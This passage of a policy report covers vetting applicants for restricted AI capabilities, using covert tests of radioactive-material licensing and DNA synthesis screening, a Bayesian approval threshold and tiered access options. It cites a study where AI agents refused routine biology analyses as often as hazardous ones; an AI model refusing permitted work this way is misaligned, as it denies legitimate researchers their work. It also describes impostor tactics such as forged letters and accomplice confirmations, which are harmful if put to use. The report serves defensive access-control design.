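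AI companies' approval systems could have the same dependency. In Wybitul's framework, a classifier decides whether an answer requires verification. If the classifier misses a dangerous answer, nobody checks the user, so even a good identity check doesn't help.

Esvelt told the senators that the companies don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. He added that the consortium had asked Congress to regulate the industry, and that neither his team nor the companies had broken any law. Gammack, who works in the industry, has signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and wants more consistent customer verification. These are reasonable explanations for uneven checks, but even without a new law, a company could have asked a customer with no laboratory why they wanted viral DNA.

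### Later tests of DNA companies

Esvelt's team tested practices as they stood in October 2023, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC), so the figures may not describe the industry today. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) planned a broader test for 2024 and 2025. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a design in which test customers with different attributes order sequences of varying risk through each company's normal process.

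Varying both the customer and the sequence would help show which check failed. A company that ships a harmless sequence to a doubtful customer may be following its normal policy, but if it recognises a dangerous sequence and still accepts the doubtful customer, its customer check has failed. EBRC planned to brief stakeholders using an anonymised report, but it does not appear to have published results.

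Several groups want such tests to become routine. EBRC (2025) asked the US government to support pilots, with an emphasis on stress tests by trusted third parties. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* proposes a target pass rate. A bipartisan Senate bill would combine mandatory screening with audits and adversarial testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

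### What carries over to AI access

The weakness that applies most directly to AI access is reliance on remote applications and documents. GAO obtained its 2007 licence largely by mail, and an applicant for AI access may never meet anyone from the approving body. The two sellers in 2022 accepted a copy without checking with the issuer, and an AI company makes the same mistake if it accepts an uploaded letter because it looks genuine.

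GAO used the NRC's website to prepare its application, and an impostor could use an AI company's published requirements in the same way. The company can still publish them if it requires at least one item that the applicant cannot produce alone, such as confirmation from a funder.

The official who approved GAO's empty company in the 2016 test accepted promises of staff and storage that did not yet exist. An AI company takes a similar risk when it accepts an applicant's attestation about security controls. For high-tier access, it can ask to see the controls working before opening the account.

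GAO also chose the category with the weaker check and showed that purchases could add up to a more dangerous quantity. An impostor could likewise seek several lower-tier AI accounts under different company names. Unlike GAO's purchases, several accounts with the same restrictions do not necessarily add up to something more capable, but the impostor would still have access if the AI provider closed one of them.

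Site inspection is often not a useful check on applicants for AI access. An empty room was a strong clue that a company had no real use for radioactive equipment, but an honest security tester may work from a spare bedroom. A visit would be more useful for a biology applicant who claims to have a laboratory. If the applicant is in another country, a local university or biosafety officer might be able to confirm that the laboratory exists.

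Radioactive sources also differ from AI access because they must be physically delivered, which gives the seller an address to check and a last chance to stop the shipment. AI access can begin as soon as the user signs in. However, the host can monitor how someone uses the model and withdraw access, whereas a seller cannot disable a radioactive source after shipping it.

Confirming a credential with its issuer will be harder for AI companies than for sellers of radioactive materials. Every US radioactive-materials licence comes from the NRC or a state regulator, so a seller knows whom to ask. No comparable licence covers the use of a restricted AI model, so a reviewer may have to contact any of thousands of employers, and a small institute may not reply. The test results support asking the issuer, but they do not show what a reviewer should conclude if no reply comes.

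The failure rates do not apply to AI access either. In the 2016 test, one of three applications succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true rate if we treat the applications as random trials. The DNA test had a larger sample but combined two kinds of check. The published results also count only false applicants, so they do not show how many honest applicants the same checks would have refused.

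### How to run an authorised test

An approving body can test its own process, but it needs clear authority first. GAO has legal power to investigate federal programmes, and the NRC warns that anyone else who seeks a licence under false pretences would break the law. A company can agree to let testers deceive its own reviewers, but it can't consent for a passport office, a university or a real scientist. The testers should take legal advice, avoid forging government documents, and use an institution's name only with its consent. Any outside firm that checks identities should also agree to the test.

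The body should settle these points before it sends the first application:

1. **Independence.** Someone who does not manage the reviewers should authorise the test in writing and choose the cases. Reviewers can know that tests happen, but not when.
2. **A contact for emergencies.** Reviewers or issuers may report a test applicant to the police, as the state did in 2022. A named person must be able to prove quickly that the test is authorised.
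3. **Harmless approval.** GAO inspected and refused each delivery, so the material never left the control of the seller or shipper. It abandoned its test of import controls partly because some sellers would not use the shipper it had vetted. An AI company should block test accounts from the restricted capability and end the test once a reviewer grants approval.
4. **One change at a time.** If an application contains a false employer, a doubtful identity and an implausible project, a refusal won't show which check worked.
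5. **Honest applications.** The test should include genuine people with awkward but true circumstances. Otherwise a reviewer who refuses everyone will get a perfect score.

In a small set of tests for the livestock virus project described earlier, a university and a small institute, both cooperating, might supply the names.

| Test application | What is untrue | What should settle it |
|---|---|---|
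| A letter that the university never wrote | Affiliation | Asking the university through an independent channel |
| A genuine letter with an altered project description | Purpose | Asking the issuer to confirm the exact text |
| A real employee who requests functions the project does not need | Purpose | Comparing the request with the project |
| A real employee whose institute is slow to reply | Nothing | Trying a funder or known collaborator |
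| A real employee whose papers carry a former surname | Nothing | Asking about the difference and confirming the explanation |

### Which results to record

The final decision is not enough. Suppose a reviewer refuses the forged university letter because the passport photograph is blurry. The body has avoided a false approval, but it has learned nothing about whether the reviewer would have contacted the university. For each application, the testers should record:

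- the decision, the access tier and the time it took;
- every check the reviewer made, including where he found the issuer's contact details;
- the check that stopped a false application, or the first one that should have done so;
- whether the reviewer reported a suspected forgery, and to whom;
- whether a refused application succeeded on a second attempt;
- for an honest applicant, what further evidence the reviewer requested and whether it led to approval.

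The body should report false approvals and false refusals separately, with the number of tests behind each figure. If a process refuses all ten false applications in a test, its true approval rate for such applications could still plausibly be as high as 26%, because a process with that rate would refuse ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even after 30 refusals out of 30, a true rate of nearly 10% would be plausible. These calculations assume that the applications are independent and similar, and they do not account for impostors who use methods the testers did not try.

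A small test can still find a specific fault, such as reviewers calling the telephone number on an applicant's letterhead. The approving body can then correct the fault and repeat the test with different names and reviewers. It should also test a new route to access, since GAO's 2022 investigators avoided the improved site visits by going straight to the sellers.

Outsiders need enough information to judge the results without learning how to repeat the deception. GAO published its main findings in 2022 and kept sensitive details for a restricted report. An AI company could similarly publish the number of test applications, how many were wrongly approved or wrongly refused, and the faults it has fixed, while withholding the documents that passed review.

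## How to weigh an application that cannot be confirmed

If a claim still cannot be verified when the application deadline passes, the approving body has to decide without knowing whether the applicant is genuine. Medicine has a formal rule for the similar decision of whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain, and an approving body can adapt it. The rule separates two questions that reviewers easily confuse: how likely the applicant's claims are to be false, and how unlikely that would have to be for approval to be worth the risk.

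### The threshold rule

The rule uses three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the applicant is false, meaning that at least one claim that matters to the decision is untrue.
- *B* is the benefit of giving access to a genuine applicant.
- *H* is the added harm of giving access to a false one.

Both *B* and *H* compare approval with refusal, so *H* leaves out any harm that a false applicant could do without the access.

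If the body approves, it gains *B* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *H* with probability *p*. Its expected gain is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. Refusal counts as zero on this scale, so approval is better only if (1 − *p*)*B* is larger than *pH*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule:

**Approve only if *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).**

Suppose approving a false application would do 99 times as much harm as approving a genuine one does good. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, and the body should approve an application only if the chance that it is false is below that.

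In the classic medical version, described in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor with no further tests to run should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). Here *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The same rule applies to applicants if we replace "has the disease" with "is genuine". *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the benefit is nine times the harm, so the doctor should treat anyone with more than a 10% chance of having the disease, and most patients just above that threshold do not have it. With a high-risk capability, the harm of approving the wrong applicant is greater than the benefit of approving a genuine one. This puts the threshold above 50%, so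 most applicants refused just below it are genuine.

The 2018 article shows that the classic formula counts the same thing twice when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. An approving body would make a similar mistake if it classed applicants as false only when it expected them to do damage, and then counted the chance of damage again in *H*. The body should use *p* only for whether the claims are true. *H* is then an average over all false applicants, including those who lied about a job title but would do no damage.

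### A worked example

To estimate *p*, a reviewer starts with the share of all applicants who are false and adjusts it after each check, according to how often false applicants get the same result compared with genuine ones. If both groups pass a check equally often, a pass does not change the estimate. This is Bayesian updating, which is simplest in odds. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) gives the formula: the odds after the evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' chances of producing that evidence.

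The figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 applicants, 5 are false. A document check passes 98% of genuine applicants and 20% of false ones. The reviewer then asks the issuer, through an independent channel, to confirm the credential. The issuer confirms 90% of genuine applicants and 2% of false ones, and otherwise does not reply. *B* is 1 and *H* is 10,000, so the threshold is about 1 in 10,000.

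| Evidence so far | Genuine applicants | False applicants | *p* | Full access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 995 | 5 | 1 in 200 | No |
| Documents pass | 975 | 1 | 1 in 976 | No |
| Documents pass, issuer confirms | 878 | 0.02 | 1 in 43,900 | Yes |
| Documents pass, issuer silent | 98 | 0.98 | about 1% | No |
| Documents pass, issuer silent, but only 30% of genuine applicants ever get a reply | 683 | 0.98 | about 0.14% | No |

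(The 0.02 means that two false applicants would get this far in every 100 groups of 1,000.)

The reviewer starts with odds of 1 false applicant to 199 genuine ones. Genuine applicants are 4.9 times as likely to pass the document check (98% against 20%), so a pass changes the odds to 1 to 975. They are also 45 times as likely to get the issuer's confirmation (90% against 2%), so if the issuer then confirms, the odds become 1 to about 43,900.

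An applicant whose documents pass is therefore 99.9% likely to be genuine, but the body should still refuse her full access until the issuer has confirmed her credentials.

The confirmation has this effect only because false applicants seldom get one. If the reviewer had called the number on a forged letter, and the forger's accomplice confirmed 90% of the time, as often as a real employer would, then real and false applicants would be confirmed equally often and *p* would stay at 1 in 976. If the accomplice always confirmed, *p* would rise slightly, to about 1 in 880, because real employers sometimes miss the call.

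### What an issuer's silence is worth

The last two rows of the table show that the weight of an unanswered inquiry depends on how often the issuer replies for genuine applicants. Silence multiplies the odds that the applicant is false by nearly ten if the issuer usually replies, but by only 1.4 if just 30% of genuine applicants ever get a reply.

Neither applicant gets full access on this evidence, but the difference between them can determine whether further evidence is enough for approval. Suppose each also names a funder who confirms the project, and this confirmation is as reliable as the issuer's in the example. *p* falls to about 1 in 31,000 for the applicant whose institute rarely replies, so the body can approve her. It falls only to about 1 in 4,500 for the applicant whose employer normally replies, which is still too high.

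The reviewer therefore needs to know how often each kind of issuer answers. He can estimate this from past inquiries about people whose claims he later confirmed another way. A large university and a twelve-person institute need separate estimates, and inquiries sent in August may too. He should also separate silence from denial. If the issuer denied half of the false applicants outright and ignored nearly all the rest, silence from a normally responsive issuer would leave *p* at about 0.5% instead of 1%, because the denials would already have removed many of the false applicants.

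Young and colleagues argue that silence is informative when a source knows the answer and would like to give a favourable one, but is reluctant to lie. To test how people reason about this, they had 325 participants read about a politician who ignored a question on whether a tax reform had worked. Participants drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister, who would know, and when someone asked the question in parliament, where lying was illegal. The researchers' model closely predicted the average answers.

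If a personnel office knows its staff and likes to help them, its silence counts against the applicant, as the minister's did. An office that never discusses employees with outsiders would be silent whether or not the applicant's claims were true. The politician in the experiment had also heard the question, whereas a reviewer whose email went to an unread inbox has learned almost nothing. The reviewer should therefore first find out whether anyone received the email. The experiment also shows only how people interpret silence, not whether they interpret it correctly.

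US gun sales show what can happen when a request is allowed to go through because a check missed its deadline. Under federal law, a dealer may complete a sale if the FBI has not decided on the buyer's background check within three business days. GAO's *Gun Control* (2016) found that in the ten fiscal years to 2015, about 6,700 firearms went to people whose domestic violence records barred them from having one. Of 59,000 denials based on domestic violence convictions, 18,000 came after the three-day deadline.

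In gun background checks, delay is a warning sign. According to Giffords' *Background Check Procedures*, delayed checks in 2022 were more than four times as likely to involve a prohibited buyer. Giffords campaigns for stricter gun laws, but the link is plausible. GAO reports that officials often had to ask state agencies for missing details before they could tell whether a conviction counted, and a buyer with no record would not prompt such an inquiry. But when an employer's holiday delays a reply, the delay does not indicate whether the applicant is honest. An approving body should therefore measure whether a missing reply predicts dishonesty in its own process, and should never approve anyone automatically when a deadline passes.

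### Documents from one source, and applicants who return

The odds can be multiplied only when each check could have failed independently of the others. Suppose an applicant sends a letter, a staff card and a contract, all from the same institute, and each passes the document check. A reviewer who treated the three results as independent would multiply by 4.9 three times, get a *p* of about 1 in 23,400, and approve full access without having asked anyone outside the application. But a forger who can make a convincing letter can probably make a convincing staff card. If anyone who passes once would pass all three times, the reviewer should multiply by 4.9 only once, which leaves *p* at 1 in 976.

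The reviewer should trace each item to whoever produced the information in it. A conference biography, a staff page and a newspaper profile may all repeat what the applicant wrote about herself. A funder's record counts separately if the funder checked her employment independently, but adds less if it copied the details from her grant form. Failures to reply can also have a single cause. If the institute has closed for the month, its unanswered telephone and unanswered email are one piece of evidence.

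Even two well-designed checks may not be fully independent. Forgers who get past the document check are likely to be more capable than those who don't, and may also be better at arranging a false confirmation. The 2% in the example should therefore be the rate among false applicants whose documents have already passed, which could be higher than the rate among all false applicants.

Repeated applications also weaken a check. If false applicants who fail the document check can try again with a new forgery, and each attempt has the same 20% chance of passing, about 67% will have passed after five attempts. Nearly all the genuine applicants will have passed too, so *p* among those who pass is about 1 in 300, hardly better than the 1 in 200 before any check. An impostor could also name a different institute each time. If each institute has a 2% chance of giving a false confirmation, the chance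 of at least one success in ten attempts is 18%.

The body can prevent this only if it recognises that the applications belong together. It can compare passport numbers, faces, devices, payment details, telephone numbers and the wording of project descriptions, as investigators did with the 38 attempts to obtain certificates in Spain. A match is only a reason to look further, because colleagues may share a computer and a university may pay for many applicants with one card. The reviewer should then judge all the linked applications together. Replacing a blurry scan gives little cause for concern, but naming a new employer after the first one denied knowing the applicant gives a great deal, even if the new employer confirms the applicant's claim.

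### How far the estimates can be wrong

An approving body will not know these numbers as exactly as the example suggests, but it can work out how wrong each one would have to be to change the decision. The table shows this for the applicant whose documents passed and whose issuer confirmed the credential, with one figure changed at a time.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Approval is still right up to about |
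|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are false | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| False applicants who pass the document check | 20% | 88% |
| False applicants whom the issuer confirms | 2% | 8.8% |
| Harm of a false approval, with *B* = 1 | 10,000 | 43,900 |

The decision would stay the same even if the document check were nearly useless, but a fairly small drop in the issuer check's reliability would reverse it. A body with limited time should therefore first find out how often a false applicant can get the issuer's confirmation, for example by running covert tests.

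**Unknown base rates.** The first figure, the share of applicants who are impostors, is the hardest to estimate because successful impostors are recorded as legitimate. *You shall not pass* says that no exact figure exists for the share of passengers with a fake ID even at airports, where staff have checked documents for decades, and guesses that it is under 1%. The share of impostors may also differ between tiers, since a more dangerous capability is likely to attract more determined impostors. Reviewers may be unable to say whether the share is 0.3% or 0.8%, but in the example either figure leads to approval because both are below the break-even figure of 2.2%.

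The base rate also affects how well people carry out the check. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, asked 78 people to compare 100 pairs of photographs, with one photograph in each pair set in an ID card. The share of fake IDs was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version of the task. Participants accepted a larger share of the fakes when fakes were rare. The 24 professionals, who had all screened IDs for at least a year, showed the same pattern. Weatherford and colleagues attribute it to people becoming readier to accept a doubtful match when they seldom see a fake. A reviewer's false pass rate in a training session full of forgeries is therefore probably lower than in his ordinary work.

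Using base rates can also be unfair to individuals. The threshold *B*/(*B* + *H*) stays the same whatever share of applicants are false, but the evidence needed to get *p* below it rises with that share. With a separate base rate for each country, an honest researcher from a country with more impostors would need stronger evidence than an equally honest one from elsewhere. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* discusses a comparable problem in forensic science. When most suspects are guilty, examiners can raise total utility by accepting weaker matches, but each innocent suspect then faces a much greater risk of a false match. An approving body can limit the unfairness by using base rates only for features that bear on the application, such as whether anyone can confirm the employer exists, and by offering every group another way to supply the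 missing evidence.

Impostors will look for the most lenient route to approval, which the example does not take into account. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants come from institutes that rarely reply, and impostors learn that reviewers excuse silence from these institutes. If four of the five false applicants now claim to work at one of them, *p* rises from 0.14% to about 1.2% for an applicant from this group whose documents pass and whose institute does not reply. The reviewers were right that silence from these institutes was weak evidence, but excusing it changed who applied. The body should regularly recalculate its estimates for each group and keep its exact weights confidential.

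An adversary could also recruit or place a genuine employee. The issuer would confirm that person's employment like anyone else's, so affiliation checks do not reduce this risk. If one applicant in 10,000 were a real employee lying about the purpose, *p* after the issuer's confirmation would be about 1 in 8,100 instead of 1 in 43,900, and the body should refuse. For the most dangerous capabilities, the body may always need evidence about the project itself as well as confirmation of employment.

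**Disputed harm estimates.** *H* combines how likely a false applicant is to attempt serious harm, how much access raises the chance of success, and how much damage would follow. Suppose a catastrophe would be 100 million times as bad as one genuine approval is good. If access raises the average false applicant's chance of causing it by 1 in 10,000, *H* is 10,000. A colleague who puts the increase at 1 in 1,000 gets an *H* of 100,000 and would refuse the applicant with the confirmed letter. The evidence is seldom strong enough to choose between the two estimates.

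Existing practice offers limited help, because the developers and funders whom Carter and Butchello interviewed had often judged the biosecurity risk of their own tools case by case, with little guidance. Carter and Butchello want assessments to draw on knowledge of how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, but acknowledge that many developers have no access to experts with that knowledge. More expertise would reduce disagreement but not settle every dispute. US auditors and the nuclear regulator, for example, disagreed about which kinds of damage from dirty bombs to count.

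The body should set a range for *H* for each capability before it sees any applicant, so that nobody can adjust it to suit a particular case. If the rule leads to the same decision at both ends of the range, the dispute over *H* does not affect the outcome. If the decisions differ, the reviewer should seek more evidence or pass the case to someone more senior.

**Capabilities available elsewhere.** A downloadable model that can do the same work reduces *H*, which counts only added harm, but it also reduces *B*, because a genuine applicant could use it too. If it provides 90% of the value to both impostors and honest users, *B* and *H* each fall by 90% and the threshold does not move. An applicant may argue that the downloadable model makes refusal pointless, but this supports approval only if that model is a better substitute for impostors than for honest users. That can happen, for example,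 when a hospital forbids its staff to use it. The reverse can happen when the restricted model's advantage is in the one difficult step that an attacker could not otherwise complete. The reviewer should ask what the alternative can do for this kind of project and check the answer with someone who has used it.

### Expected value and precaution

The threshold rule rests on expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. *Rational decision making in medicine* defends this approach on the grounds that no rival to expected utility theory meets all the mathematical conditions for a rational choice. It also argues that because evidence comes in degrees but a doctor must either act or not, a threshold is useful for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to act. Approving bodies need a threshold for the same reason. Without one, two reviewers with the same doubts about an applicant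 can reach opposite decisions without being able to explain why.

One argument for more precaution is that an average hides how large the worst loss could be. On the expected-value view, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000 is exactly as bad as a certain loss of 1. An insurer can reason this way because it survives its bad years and collects premiums in the good ones, but the loss from a released pathogen could not be recovered later. The people harmed would also mostly be outsiders, while the benefit of an approval goes largely to the applicant and the company. A patient who accepts a risky treatment, by contrast, gets both the benefit and the harm. Small risks also accumulate, so after 1,000 approvals, each with a 1 in 43,900 chance of being false, there is about a 2% chance that at least one was false.

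The most extreme precaution is to refuse whenever a catastrophe is possible. That would mean refusing everyone, since *p* is never zero, and refusals can also contribute to catastrophes. Carter and Butchello point out that biological AI tools could help people prepare for and respond to pandemics, and they count access for legitimate users as part of that benefit. If a vaccine arrives late because its designers could not get approval, people may die without anyone ever connecting their deaths to the decision.

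A more workable form of precaution sets minimum requirements that no calculation can override. Carter and Butchello's framework requires a specific project for the riskiest downloadable tools, however trustworthy the user seems. Similarly, under the US rules in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must be able to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who a customer is, and must have procedures for cases where it cannot, including when to refuse an account. The rules do not provide for weighing that belief against the profit from the account.

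Another approach is to choose the option that the decision-maker would regret least if it turned out to be wrong. Djulbegovic and colleagues compared this approach with expected utility in a 2014 survey of 41 people, nearly all practising physicians. The survey's vignettes gave the probability above which treatment was justified. Fewer participants chose to treat as the benefits shrank relative to the harms, which both approaches predict. A model that mixed intuition with calculation matched their choices better than either approach alone. The survey describes how doctors decide and does not show that they should decide that way.

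Regret would be a particularly poor guide for approving access. A reviewer may read in the news about an impostor he approved, but he will probably never hear again of an honest scientist he refused. He would regret only his mistaken approvals, and so would refuse too often. Since intuition is likely to enter the decision anyway, he should write down his estimate of *p* before he looks at the threshold.

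For capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, meeting the threshold should be necessary but not sufficient for approval. The body sets the threshold using the pessimistic end of the range for *H* and refuses if *p* is above it. Even if *p* is below it, the body requires at least one independent confirmation of the affiliation and one of the project, and limits the number of approvals in force at any time. These requirements protect mainly against errors in the numbers, such as counting three documents from one forger as three successful checks. They also exclude some honest people whom nobody can vouch for, which is hard to justify for less dangerous tiers, where the body can use the expected-value rule alone.

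### Who signs off

The people who set the threshold should not be the ones who apply it to a particular applicant. In US banking, the identity programme is part of a wider compliance programme that the bank's board must approve, according to the FDIC (2024), a federal bank regulator. The board is responsible for the rules, and staff apply them to customers. Similarly, an AI company's board or senior leadership could approve the ranges for *B* and *H*, the minimum requirements for each tier and the list of people who may approve access. The company's leaders would then be answerable for how much risk it accepts, and a reviewer under pressure could point to a rule that someone else wrote.

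For a low tier, one trained reviewer can decide. For a high tier, the reviewer who did the checks should recommend a decision, and a second person from the safety or security team who has had no contact with the applicant should make it. If the purpose is technical, an expert in the field should also assess whether the project needs the capability. Any of them should be able to stop an approval, and only someone outside the sales organisation should be able to overrule them.

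Sales staff should have no part in the decision because the contract gives them a share of *B* while *H* falls on other people. Even an honest salesperson who has spent six months winning a customer will tend to find the customer's explanation for a missing document reasonable. Carter and Butchello found in their interviews that commercial considerations already enter some access decisions. A well-funded front organisation could exploit this by offering a large contract with a short deadline.

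Sales staff may still have useful information. If one of them has visited the applicant's laboratory, the reviewer should record what that person saw and weigh it as evidence, bearing in mind that the applicant arranged the visit. If the company judges reviewers only by the impostors they let in, their safest policy is to refuse everyone, so it should also judge them on false refusals and delays.

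### What the record contains

The US banking rule in the eCFR provides a minimum for the record: the customer's identifying information, a description of each document the bank relied on, the methods and results of any other checks, and how the bank resolved any substantive discrepancy. The last item is especially useful for access decisions because it prevents a reviewer from quietly ignoring a contradiction. Banks keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes and the rest for five years after making the record.

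One part of the banking rule does not work well for AI access. A bank may finish verifying a customer within a reasonable time after opening the account, since it can freeze the money if something is wrong. An AI company cannot take back an answer that a user has read.

An access decision needs further entries, because it depends on judgements that a bank does not have to make:

1. the state of each claim (confirmed, unverifiable, contradicted or shown to be forged) and the evidence for it;
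2. every attempt to reach an issuer, with the date, the source of the contact details and the result, including silence;
3. which pieces of evidence share a source, and any linked applications;
4. the estimated range for *p*, and the range for *H* that applied on that date;
5. the decision, the names of those who made it, and any disagreement between them;
6. any contact with sales staff or executives about the application;
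7. what further evidence would change the decision.

The body should keep these records for approvals as well as refusals. When GAO studied gun background checks, it could analyse nearly 800,000 denials but none of the checks that the FBI had allowed to proceed, because the FBI must delete the identifying information from those within 24 hours. That rule protects lawful buyers' privacy, but it also prevented GAO from looking for mistaken approvals. Wybitul raises the same privacy concern about AI access, because linking real identities to requests risks surveillance and leaks. A company can reduce the risk by storing identity documents apart from the reasons for the decision and limiting who can see both.

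Suppose the researcher with the livestock virus project has a deadline that passes without a reply from her institute or her funder. Using the invented figures from the worked example, the main entries might be as follows.

| Entry | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Identity | Confirmed by passport check |
| Affiliation | Unverifiable; institute exists, but did not answer a letter to its registered address or calls to a number from an independent directory |
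| Purpose | Plausible; the requested functions suit a diagnostic test, but nobody outside the application has confirmed the project |
| Weight of silence | Low for the institute, which has 12 staff; unknown for the funder |
| Estimate of *p* | Between 0.1% and 1% |
| Threshold for full access | About 0.01% |
| Decision | Full access refused because of insufficient confirmation; no finding of dishonesty |
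| What would change it | Independent confirmation of her post and her project, for example from a collaborator at a known institution |

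## What to offer an applicant whose claims remain unconfirmed

The reviewer has refused full access to the researcher with the livestock virus project, but he can still offer her something more limited. The approving body should grant only what it could tolerate if the unconfirmed claim were false. To apply this test, the reviewer assumes a stranger wrote the director's letter, works out what the stranger could do with each option, and rules out any whose consequences the body could not accept.

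The body should set the limit on tolerable harm for each capability before it sees any applicant, as with its estimates of harm. The limit must be above zero, because a body that tolerated no harm would have to refuse everyone. The options below are for applicants whose claims the reviewer could neither confirm nor contradict. Someone who sent a forged document should not get even a smaller grant.

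### Refusal, a hold and the ordinary model

Refusing an impostor keeps them away from the restricted model, but they can still download a different model or apply elsewhere under another name. Refusing a genuine applicant denies them the whole benefit of access. Refusal is right when the applicant has no more evidence to offer and even the smallest useful grant of access would be too dangerous if they were an impostor.

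A hold keeps the application open while the applicant obtains specific evidence, such as a funder's confirmation of the project. It gives an impostor no more access than a refusal would, but it delays a genuine applicant, whose grant may expire in the meantime. The reviewer should name the evidence needed and set a decision date, so that the hold doesn't become a refusal that nobody has to justify. On that date, the reviewer should decide using whatever evidence has arrived.

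The applicant can also use the ordinary model with its public safeguards. This gives an impostor no more access than any other customer has, but the safeguards may let harmful requests through. Wintermute (2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine analyses adapted from published biology papers and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biosecurity hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Most refusals came from provider filters that run before the model starts reasoning about the task.

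How much a genuine applicant loses by being limited to the ordinary model depends heavily on which model that is. Interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggest that safeguards often restrict well-meant uses of coding agents in biology. A provider may also pass a request to a less capable model, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes for virology, toxicology and molecular design. The reviewer should try a typical task from the project on the ordinary model before telling the applicant that it is adequate.

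### A lower tier or a sponsor

A lower tier gives the applicant only the capabilities whose misuse the body can tolerate, given the evidence it has. Carter and Butchello describe how Google DeepMind does this with AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version the company hosts, while people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the model's weights. A user whose affiliation is in doubt still gets predictions but cannot modify the model or pass it on.

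An impostor given lower-tier access can still do whatever that tier allows for as long as the access lasts. A genuine applicant gains little if her project depends on a function the lower tier lacks. The offer is also useless if the lower tier requires the same unconfirmed claim.

If a trusted institution sponsors the applicant, she can have the capability she asked for while the institution oversees her work and answers for it. This stops impostors who cannot persuade any institution to back them, and gives the approving body someone to call if the use looks odd. The applicant still prompts the model herself, so an inattentive sponsor adds little protection. A genuine applicant has to find a willing institution and may have to share unpublished ideas with it.

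Sponsors take on obligations too. Under OpenAI's terms for biology access, a customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover third-party claims that result from use in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to do so. A university may be unwilling to accept that liability for someone it doesn't employ. The approving body could make sponsorship easier by limiting the liability for a short, well-defined project.

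### Intermediated access

In intermediated access, approved staff operate the model and the applicant receives only reviewed results. Anthropic has a similar managed-service rule for security firms that use Claude to work for customers. The firm's staff run the model and review the finished work before the customer receives it, and the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The firm needs separate approval for each service. To apply, it explains who operates the model and what customers receive, and names a security contact and the company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

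Anthropic wrote this rule for service firms, and the published requirements apply to the firm rather than its customers. A body that adapted the arrangement for unverified applicants would have to add a check on each request. In the livestock virus case, the researcher could send the viral sequences and a test specification to a university laboratory that already has access. Its staff would run the model, and a biologist there would check that the results contained only what a diagnostic test needs.

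An impostor who went through the laboratory could not experiment with prompts, switch to another project or sell a login. He might still get a harmful result past a biologist who did not recognise it as harmful, or split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests to several operators, so the approving body needs a record of requests across all its operators.

The arrangement also slows genuine users down and makes them less independent. Carter and Butchello describe a US national laboratory that runs a detailed epidemic model on behalf of federal agencies. The laboratory runs the scenarios an agency requests, and its experts explain the results in a series of briefings. But the full model needs so much computing power that its use is limited, and the laboratory has found few journals willing to publish results from a model that others cannot inspect. A researcher who works through an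 operator could also have trouble publishing, and she would be unable to follow up an unexpected result straight away.

### Time-limited access in a controlled environment

Here the applicant prompts the model herself, but only for a fixed period and in a workspace that the approving body controls. Another US national laboratory in Carter and Butchello's case studies applies a strict version to systems that link AI models to laboratory experiments, which outsiders can use only on site and under direct supervision. For remote users, a host could record every exchange and block downloads.

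These controls make it harder to take away large amounts of material or pass the access on, and a supervisor can end a suspicious session. But an impostor can still remember what he reads, and a remote user can photograph the screen. An impostor may also get all he needs in the first hour, before the time limit ends his access. For a genuine applicant, remote access of this kind is close to full access, but on-site access may require travel and a visa.

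### Choosing between the options

The threshold rule from the worked example applies to each option separately, because each has its own benefit to a genuine applicant (*B*) and its own added harm from an applicant whose claims are false (*H*). The figures in this table are invented. The last three columns give the expected gain over refusal, (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, for different values of *p*, the probability that the applicant's claims are false.

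| Option | *B* | *H* | Threshold | Gain at *p* = 0.1% | Gain at *p* = 1% | Gain at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | 0.2 | 2 | 9.1% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Intermediated access | 0.5 | 20 | 2.4% | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.53 |
| Time-limited, controlled access | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% | 0.70 | −0.21 | −4.2 |
| Full access | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | −9.0 | −99 | −499 |

At *p* = 1%, full access would be a serious mistake, but intermediated access is worth granting. It gives a genuine applicant half the benefit of full access and reduces the harm from a false applicant from 10,000 to 20. This raises the highest *p* at which access is worth granting to 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%.

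An option can also pass its threshold without being the best choice. When *p* is between about 1.6% and 2.4%, intermediated access is better than refusal, but the lower tier is better than both. The reviewer put the researcher's *p* between 0.1% and 1%. Intermediated access is worthwhile across that whole range, but controlled access is worthwhile only at the lower end, so he should offer her intermediated access unless he can narrow the estimate.

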